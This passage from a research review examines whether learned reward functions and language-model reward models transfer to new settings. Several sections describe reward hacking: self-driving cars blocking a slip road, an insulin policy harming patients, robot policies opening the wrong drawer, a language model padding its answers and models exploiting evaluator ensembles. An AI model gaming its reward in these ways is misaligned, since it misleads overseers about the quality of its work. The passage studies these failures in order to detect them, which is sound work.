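Researchers also use their knowledge of the true reward to choose the form of the learned one. Fu and colleagues made the learned reward depend only on the state in their transfer tests, but dropped this restriction in their imitation tests, where transfer didn't matter. They prove that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. But learning a state-only reward recovers the true reward only if the true reward also depends on the state alone. *f-IRL* (2020), which learns state-only rewards by a different method, claims robustness under the same condition.

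An experimenter who wrote a maze's reward as a function of position knows that it depends only on the state. Restricting the learned reward to that form gives the learner part of the answer, because it rules out rewards for repeating the old movements before the learner has seen any data. Success in the new maze shows that demonstrations can supply the rest of the reward, but not that they could have revealed its form. We don't know what form human values take, and people may object to some actions, such as lying, whatever the results.

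Researchers can also use the true reward to choose an agent's settings and decide when to stop training. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out that this is common in imitation research, although anyone who had the true reward could train on it directly. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and simulated practitioners who each picked the best of 25 combinations of settings. When the practitioners picked by true return, some agents did much better than the expert. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the selection, since the agents were trained only to match the expert.

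They then tried substitutes that don't need the true reward. The best was the distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations. Practitioners who used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings got returns similar to the demonstrator's. The learned reward's own score was a poor guide, partly because adversarial methods keep changing the reward during training, so scores from different runs aren't comparable.

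This helps with imitation but not much with transfer. After the wall in the maze moves, a good route passes through places that the demonstrator never visited. A practitioner who picks the policy closest to the old demonstrations might therefore pick one that walks up to the wall and stays there.

### Rewards that couldn't train a new policy

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. The paper studies rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A policy acts in a simulator, and a labeller compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour. A program fits a reward to these comparisons, the policy trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats.

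A formula produced the labels by applying the softmax rule from the tea and coffee example, with b = 1, to the total true reward in each clip. The learner used the same rule as its model of the human, so that model was exactly right.

After the cycle ended, the researchers froze the reward and used it to train new policies from random starting points, with the same algorithm and settings. They scored the new policies with the true reward. Their main test used Half-Cheetah, where the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons and varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

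More training raised the original policy's return but lowered the returns of new policies trained on the learned rewards. Someone who judged the rewards by the original policy's return would have preferred the ones that worked worst for training a new policy.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the clips were responsible. With 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered a wider range. A new policy starts by moving at random, and comparisons between good runners provide little information about which clumsy movements are closer to running.

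A second test used a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned points for staying in the inside room. The original policy spent most of its time there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. The neural network still scored the squares in the outside room, and some of those scores were wrongly high. With a single learned reward, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

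The researchers then trained an ensemble of five reward networks on different resamplings of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. With the averaged reward, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Suppose the correct score for an inside square is 10, and one network wrongly gives an outside square 20 while the other four give it 0. The outside square's average is 4, so the agent stays inside. If all five networks gave that square 20, averaging wouldn't help.

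These tasks were simple, and McKinney and colleagues don't know whether failures in harder tasks have the same causes, or whether ensembles and shorter practice would prevent them. In a smaller grid world, extra practice didn't noticeably harm the new policies, but it did increase the distance between the learned and true rewards on a standard measure that ignores potential shaping and scale. Someone relying on that measure would have wrongly expected the new policies to perform worse.

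### Repairing a reward that a person wrote

Later results were better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written and learn a correction g to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

In a traffic simulation, the written reward was the average speed of the vehicles. Self-driving cars increased it by blocking a slip road to keep other vehicles off the motorway. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the written reward led to savings that harmed the patient's health. In a pandemic simulation, the written reward omitted the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules even when few people were infected.

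To find such errors, the method compares the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. It then adjusts g to fit the preferences between the two behaviours. Where possible, it lowers the score of the rejected behaviour instead of raising the score of the preferred one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated McKinney and colleagues' test in all three simulations, with three random seeds in each. The new policies were near-optimal. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the glucose policy eventually deteriorated. The researchers therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

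Moderate training is reasonable advice for someone who needs a working policy. But if maximising the repaired reward more effectively makes the policy worse, the reward is probably still wrong somewhere, and moderate training just stops before the policy exploits the error. The researchers noticed the decline because they could plot the true return. A hospital that had only the repaired reward might have seen its score rise throughout.

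The researchers also used the true reward to generate all the preferences because, they say, collecting enough from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. They note that the returns of rival methods rose and fell as more preferences were added, which makes those methods impractical "without ground-truth evaluation", since nobody could tell which version to keep.

One of their theorems gives a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the true reward. If the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a comparison of every relevant pair of behaviours. Like most of the evidence on transfer, this guarantee is comparative, so it is weak when the reference policy is poor.

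### Scores that mislead

Researchers can measure the wrong thing even when the true reward is available. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined two common kinds of score for learned rewards in robotics. One measures how close the learned weights are to the true weights, and the other measures how much true reward the robot collects when it plans with the learned weights.

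In their example, a vehicle drives to a goal along a smooth curve. Its user cares equally about a short path and a comfortable ride, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The table compares two estimates by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Estimated weights | Closeness to the true weights | Shortfall in return, first goal | Shortfall in return, second goal |
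|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B: (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The weights are equally close, but B does much worse than A for the first goal and better for the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both kinds of score can be useless in the worst case. Weights almost perfectly aligned with the true ones can still lead to an unlimited loss, and training on a learned reward can give nearly perfect results in one environment but earn almost no true reward in another.

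They also checked how often this matters in less extreme cases, using randomly generated users and tasks. The average correlation between returns in the training and test environments was 0.44 for a navigation task, 0.48 for a driving task and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. A good score in one environment can therefore be weak evidence about performance in another. The weights in these tests were random guesses rather than the output of a learning method, so the figures don't measure how often learned rewards fail to transfer.

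A third kind of score can be computed without the true reward. It measures how well the learned reward predicts which of two options a person will choose. Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider it suitable for studies with real users, but they also consider it indirect and dependent on which choices the researchers include.

### Predicting choices that were set aside

To use this kind of score, researchers set aside some of a person's choices, learn a reward from the rest and check whether it predicts the ones they set aside. This catches a reward that fits only the choices it was learned from. But if all the choices come from the same circumstances, the check misses errors that affect behaviour only in other circumstances. In the yard, a reward that wrongly subtracts 30 points for the right-hand gate still perfectly predicts every new walk through the left gate.

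*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports the same problem with reward models for language systems. Models that performed similarly on familiar data could give very different rewards once training on those rewards had changed the language system's answers.

An average can also hide a serious error within familiar data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied Robometer, a model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Most failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer ranked those correctly about 91% of the time. Wrong drawers made up 17%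 of the failures, so the overall figure was

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

A better test would set aside choices made in unusual circumstances instead of a random sample. An observer could learn the reward from days when both gates were open and test it on days when one was closed. This would test transfer without the true reward, but only for changes that have already happened. It also can't separate a person's values from their mistakes. If the walker has never noticed the left gate, a reward that wrongly includes a liking for the right gate will still predict their walks very well.

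### Training new policies

Retraining can reveal failures that don't show up in the original policy, even if nobody knows the true reward. In the two-room task, an observer could have seen that some new policies behaved quite differently from the original one, which would have been reason enough to distrust the learned reward.

Checking whether new policies trained on a learned reward agree misses errors that lead them all to the same wrong behaviour. If a learned reward for a simulated walker omits flowers, every new policy will take the shortest route across the flower bed, and the reward will look reliable. The score on the learned reward doesn't expose the problem, because policies are trained to maximise it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment that kept training policies on a frozen learned reward. This worked where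 the learned reward already captured the true one and led to reward hacking where it didn't. Having the true reward made it possible to tell these cases apart.

Rising success at the intended task is not enough to validate a learned reward either. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot policy on Robometer's scores, it opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often.

| Reward used for training | Change in successes | Change in wrong drawers opened |
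|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True completion of the task | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

On a physical robot, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

Luo and colleagues can often predict this before training. They assume that training raises the average score but penalises departures from the starting policy, with a strength β. If the penalty is strong, the share p of attempts that end in a given outcome changes according to

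d ln p / d(1/β) = (average score of that outcome) − (average score of all attempts).

For the wrong drawer this is 0.61 − 0.32 = 0.29, and for a success it is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. Both are positive, so both outcomes become more common and attempts that achieve little become less common. The prediction was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the nine before training. In a task where some outcomes compete directly, such as stacking one cube or another, the comparison must be with the attempts that the wrong outcome would replace.

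This check needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, and people can label the attempts from video. But the labels must distinguish the harmful outcome from other failures, so someone has to think of that outcome first. If the robot also scratched the cabinet and nobody had a label for scratches, the check would not show whether training would make them more common.

### Agreement between learned rewards

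Researchers can also learn several rewards independently and compare them. Differences between them are evidence that the data don't settle a question. If the rewards score the new flowers in the yard differently, for example, a cautious machine could ask the walker before crossing. Agreement is harder to interpret, because rewards that share data or assumptions can share errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the members differed from the earliest stage of training rather than only in the last. Some ways of exploiting the reward still worked because every member made a similar mistake. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving had earlier found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, which they attributed partly to the members all starting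 from the same language model.

Using evaluators from different developers doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit them. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on the average verdict of four evaluators (itself and three fixed models from other developers). The rewards became smoother, but the model still found strategies that worked on evaluators in general. The paper compares averaging to polling a group of people, which reduces noise but can't fully remove systematic bias.

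Rewards learned from demonstrations can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose a walker takes the right-hand gate because she has never noticed the left-hand one. If five learners all assume that she knows about both gates, they will all infer that she prefers the right-hand one. They could agree on this wrong reward even if they used different data and algorithms.

### People's judgement of the behaviour

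The remaining option is to show people what a policy does and ask whether they approve. This can catch errors that no other check would find. Anyone watching the robot would see it open the wrong drawer, and the walker would probably notice trampled flowers even without having mentioned flowers.

Asking people to judge a policy works less well when its consequences are slow or hard to see. A person watching a few hours of the insulin policy might approve of a dose that does harm over several weeks. People can also misjudge what they see, and Hussenot and colleagues warn that choosing policies by biased human judgement can produce biased policies. The choice of judges matters too, because the people a policy harms may not be among those asked about it.

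All four checks can miss an error that the data and the judges share. Suppose a machine had learned from builders' choices in the 1950s, when asbestos was a popular insulator because it was cheap and resisted fire. Many builders and residents didn't know how dangerous the fibres were, so the learned reward would favour asbestos. It would correctly predict held-out choices. New policies trained on it would consistently specify asbestos, rewards learned from other builders would also favour it, and residents who inspected the finished houses would be satisfied because the walls were warm and fireproof.

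Medical records could eventually reveal this error, because they measure a consequence the builders didn't take into account. Luo and colleagues recommend making such independent measurements while a policy is training, and in their simulator the drawer positions provide them. For human values, researchers could measure specific things people care about, such as health or income, but they would have to know which ones to measure and how much each matters. The learned reward was supposed to provide part of that knowledge.

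## Transfer tests with human behaviour and judgements

In a few studies, researchers have learned a reward from people and then tested it in a different setting. None of them could write down the people's true reward. Some compared the rewards learned from different groups, while others checked the learned reward against fresh judgements from the new setting.

### Sharing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to learn altruism from people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scores 10 points for every onion soup they deliver in a 60-second round. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, but the cook on the right has to walk a long way to fetch them. The cook on the left can put an onion on a bridge between the two halves, which saves the other cook the walk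 but leaves the giver less time to make soup.

The 300 participants lived in the United States, and 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had led Oliveira and colleagues to expect more sharing from the Latino group. Everyone played the left-hand cook in the first and third rounds. The participants didn't know that the right-hand cook was a program. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round the participants switched to the right-hand side, and the program gave onions to a random half of them and none to the rest.

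In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but individuals varied so much (standard deviations 0.28 and 0.21) that the two groups overlapped heavily. Men shared more than women, and they made up 48% of the Latino group but 22% of the White group. The group difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but they sorted the IRL training data by cultural group alone, so the two learned rewards probably also reflect the difference in gender mix.

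To prepare that data, they cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short traces. Each trace began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 traces ended with the onion on the bridge. The reward was a neural network that took as input 18 numerical features of the state, which the researchers chose by hand, such as the cook's distance from the stove and whether the other cook had an onion. The method trained a policy on the current reward, compared the states the policy visited with the states people had visited, and adjusted the reward to reduce the difference.

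This gave one reward for each group. For comparison, the researchers learned two more, one from the traces that ended on the bridge and one from those that didn't. Both groups' rewards gave a high value to onions in the cook's own pot. The Latino reward gave a higher value to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding an onion than the White reward did.

### New kitchens, then money

The first transfer test used six new kitchens. In three of them, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it. In two it took more, and in one about the same. The researchers kept the learned rewards fixed and calculated

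sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking.

The ratio was higher for the Latino reward in every kitchen, so the learned difference between the groups held when the layout changed. But the ratio describes the learned rewards, and the participants had played only in the original kitchen. The test can't show how much either group would have shared if helping had required a longer walk.

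The second test replaced onions with money. An agent starts with 5 units and another agent with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at every step, and both receive a salary from time to time, though the other agent's is much smaller. At each step, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. With X for its own balance and Y for the other agent's, its reward was roughly

r = [X > 0] + w[Y > 0] − [X = 0],

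where each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it isn't. The weight w came from the kitchen. It was 0.08 for the White reward and 0.27 for the Latino one, with 0 and 1 for the two comparison rewards.

The agent with the Latino reward donated more often, and this held when the researchers changed the length of the task and the size of the expenses. This is unsurprising, because the two groups' formulas differ only in w, and a higher w makes it more rewarding to keep the other agent out of poverty. People supplied much of the new goal, as they did for the care robot that learned from feeding and then had to scratch an itch. The researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource" by hand, and they added the penalty for running out of money.

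Whether learned values are portable depends on whether people who share more onions also give away more money. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this with Latino and White participants, and they say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. They also give a reason why one narrow task may not be enough. In a study by Cronk, Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing matters this much, w may not be a stable property of a person.

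The researchers didn't run a cloned policy in the new settings, so they can't say whether the learned reward did better than one. They also had no human behaviour from those settings to compare it with, so they can't say how close it came to what people wanted. The simulated tests could address both questions.

In the third round of the original game, participants who had received onions in the second round roughly doubled their own sharing, while the others hardly changed. So for half the participants, a reward learned from the first round was out of date within minutes. They may have come to care more about the other cook, or may have cared about returning favours all along. The learned reward couldn't represent a wish to return favours, because the 18 features include no record of past help.

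### How reward models learn from comparisons

Much more evidence comes from reward models, which developers use to train language models. A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. Developers replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, then train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry rule, is the softmax rule from the tea and coffee example with b = 1. Under this rule, a person has a 73% chance of preferring the first answer if it scores 1 point higher than the second, and a 95% chance if it scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

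To test transfer, researchers train the model on comparisons from one setting and use it to predict comparisons from another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy in the usual way, as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%.

### Transfer to other languages and tasks

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, consider a developer who has human comparisons in a source domain but only unlabelled text in the target domain. Their method, DIAL, adds two output layers to one language model. One learns to predict the source preferences. The other, a critic, learns to tell source text from target text, while the language model learns internal representations that make this difficult. TraIRL used a similar idea to find what different robot bodies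 had in common.

Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + KW/2,

where W measures the distance between the two domains and K limits how quickly the reward can change from one input to a nearby one. The theorem assumes a single true reward for both domains. They also acknowledge that the model could find a shortcut that makes the domains look alike without carrying over the concept that matters.

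Their best-known test used questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations. They trained on English text and tested on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The table gives average accuracy over the nine combinations of forum and language.

| Training | Accuracy on the translated text |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original language model | 0.56 |
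| English preferences | 0.621 |
| English preferences and unlabelled translations (DIAL) | 0.661 |
| Preferences in the target language | 0.66 |
| Preferences in both languages | 0.68 |

The gain of four percentage points raises the margin over guessing by a third. DIAL also did about as well as a model trained on labels in the target language, so little of the remaining error came from the change of language. But the translated examples kept the original judgements, so the result shows only that a reward learned from Reddit users can still predict their preferences after translation. People in Korea might prefer different answers.

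Transfer to a different task was much harder. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on short fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, then used them to score whole essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, while a model trained on whole essays reached 0.855. Scoring a whole essay also requires judging how well its parts work together, and the fragments contain little evidence about that.

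The other two tests had better results. Accuracy rose from 0.671 to 0.703 when the source text was formal and the target was ordinary internet writing. It rose from 0.845 to 0.920 when the model had only ten labelled examples, though in that case the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same source.

### Transfer between collections of judgements

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) transferred reward models between three collections of preferences about helpful answers, gathered by different organisations. They mainly studied strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but they also trained reward models on the original labels for reference. The table gives the accuracy of these reference models, which used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

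| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every model did best on the collection it was trained on. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored almost 12 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than the model trained on that collection. Training on a different collection lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across two families of language model and all the collections, including three about avoiding harm.

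Always picking the longer answer would do nearly as well as the weakest of these transfers. On Anthropic Helpful, this rule would be right for about 59% of pairs, compared with 61.0% for the model trained on HelpSteer3. The rule would do badly on the three collections about avoiding harm, where the preferred answer is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs.

Le and colleagues point out that the collections differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference caused the losses. The prompts in HelpSteer3 are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful. The judges also differ, and in UltraFeedback the judge was GPT-4. If two groups of judges want different things, a reward that captures the first group's preferences perfectly should lose accuracy on the second group's. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the reward failed to transfer, or that it correctly represents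 the values of people who disagree with the new judges.

Reward models often fail to account for differences between users, even within one benchmark. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that called for different preferences, with two paraphrases of each prompt. The best model picked the right candidate answer only 49.27% of the time.

### Changes in wording and format

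A reward model should stay accurate when a change to the text doesn't affect the merits of the answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on an existing benchmark after making 28 such changes, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors or putting quotation marks around everything. Accuracy dropped substantially, and in some cases the models did worse than guessing. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that had been most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

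The mathematics questions gave the clearest evidence of a shallow cue. In the original benchmark, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics was the same, so the format must have contributed to the scores.

They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If s is the human score for answer y, and ỹ is the paraphrase, training minimised the average of

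(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where α sets how strongly the model must treat the two alike. The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way.

| Type of question | Usual training, original | Usual training, altered | Paraphrase training, original | Paraphrase training, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
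| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training lowered accuracy on the original questions but raised it on the altered ones, except for safety. It also helped with kinds of change that the model hadn't encountered in training.

New questions can expose weaknesses too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to the same benchmark, built mostly from unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a model must pick the best of four answers instead of two. If a model is right in 95% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank the best answer above all three others 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. That would account for nine of the 20 points, and the rest probably reflects harder or less familiar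 questions.

### Predicting a judgement and optimising for it

All of these accuracy figures measure how well a reward model predicts judgements of existing answers. Developers use reward models for the more demanding task of optimising answers, either by generating several and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection) or by using reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers.

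Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.01 points for each word. The labellers cared only about correctness, and every answer they saw had 50 to 150 words. A correct answer scores at least 2.5 and a wrong one at most 1.5, so the reward model correctly predicts every choice between a correct and a wrong answer. A language model trained on this reward can gain 2 points by getting a hard question right, or 8.5 points by adding 850 words of padding. It will learn to pad, and no test on answers of the original length would have revealed the problem.

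Benchmarks of predictive accuracy are an uncertain guide to results after optimisation. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n selection, and describe them as a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. But a high-scoring reward model could still give poor results there if it came from a different line of language models than the policy. They conclude that choosing the top-scoring model on a benchmark doesn't ensure a good outcome.

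*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports weaker relationships between benchmark scores and results for preferences that vary between users. The rank correlation for its own benchmark was 0.26 with best-of-n selection and 0.37 with reinforcement learning, while two earlier benchmarks reached at most 0.14. All these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the study ranked only six reward models, so they are probably rough estimates.

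More robust prediction seems to help with optimisation. Wu and colleagues used their reward models to choose among 64 answers, and in some comparisons the paraphrase-trained model's choices beat the usual model's up to 59% of the time. However, another language model judged the answers, so the result might partly reflect preferences it shares with the paraphrase-trained model.

Wu and Choudhury used a more objective measure. They trained a language model to either help with or refuse questions that sounded harmful, and they knew the correct response to each one. After each round of training, DIAL adapted the reward model to the language model's latest answers without new human labels. The language model improved faster than with a fixed reward and did better on a separate set of questions. As in a simulator, the researchers had the true reward. The setting was also simple, because each question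 called for one of two responses.

### Whether pretraining supplies the right concepts

If language models learn evaluative concepts from human text, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, the preference data may only need to indicate which of these concepts matter. The study of 50 short actions gave some evidence that human-like representations help. The translation results suggest the same, and Wu and Choudhury cite two 2024 studies in which reward models trained in one language transferred well to others.

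Le and colleagues tested the idea more directly by penalising a reward model when its internal representations moved away from those of the pretrained model. When a Llama model learned from a weaker model's labels on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. But with a different family of language models, the penalty lowered accuracy on the same transfer from 59.4% to 56.8%. Strengthening the penalty also generally reduced accuracy, so staying close to the pretrained model helped only up to a point.

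The evidence for shallow cues is hard to reconcile with the more optimistic version of this view. The model that lost over 20 points when the formats changed had been pretrained, as had every other model in that study. Wu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models might do better, but size didn't remove the problem within that range.

An experiment by Wu and Choudhury suggests why. Each question listed five foods and asked for the odd one out. In one version of the training data, four of the foods were always fruit, so "pick the odd one out" and "pick the one that isn't fruit" gave the same answers. On lists from other categories, the reward model often did no better than guessing. A pretrained language model presumably has both concepts, but the labels didn't distinguish between them, just as CoinRun's training levels, which always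 had the coin at the end, didn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. DIAL learned the intended rule with the help of unlabelled lists from the new category.

Pretraining therefore seems to make suitable concepts available without ensuring that the reward depends on them. This is still useful, because choosing between concepts a model already has is easier than building new ones. Developers can rule out some shallow cues by varying them, as the paraphrase training did. But they have to suspect a cue first, and a cue that has always accompanied good answers is easy to overlook.

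### Comparison with simulated control

| | Simulated control | Altruism game | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A few terms that the experimenters wrote | Learned from 18 hand-picked features | Learned from text |
| Source of evidence | Programs trained on the true reward | People playing against the clock | People, or sometimes a language model, comparing answers |
| What changed | Bodies, walls, starting points, tasks | Kitchen layout, then the task | Language, wording, task, judges |
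| Standard of success | Return on the true reward | Same ordering of the two groups | Agreement with new judgements |

Reward models do the most to close the gap in complexity. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be weighing accuracy, tone, safety and length at once, and nobody has to write out these considerations. The altruism game is much closer to simulated control in complexity, and the donation task reduced what was learned in the game to a single weight.

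Both kinds of test use evidence from real people, but neither shows whether the learner can separate people's values from their mistakes. A participant who shared no onions may have been selfish, or too busy with the controls to notice the call for help. Tests of reward models treat the recorded judgement as correct. If raters in both settings prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, a reward model that has learned this preference will score highly for transfer.

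The tests covered varied but modest changes. People already know how to make the choices that a translated answer or a rearranged kitchen presents. Accuracy fell furthest behind when the task or the collection of judgements changed. As with any test on held-out choices, researchers could measure these losses only for changes that had already happened.

Tests with human behaviour and judgements mostly lack the comparison between learned rewards and copying that was central to the simulated tests. An equivalent test would train one language model on a learned reward and another to imitate good answers, then give both unfamiliar problems. Wu and Choudhury cite work by Sun and colleagues (2024) in which reward models transferred better than imitation from easy mathematics problems to hard ones. This supports the claim that rewards can transfer better than copied behaviour, but most questions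 about what people value lack the checkable answers that mathematics problems have.
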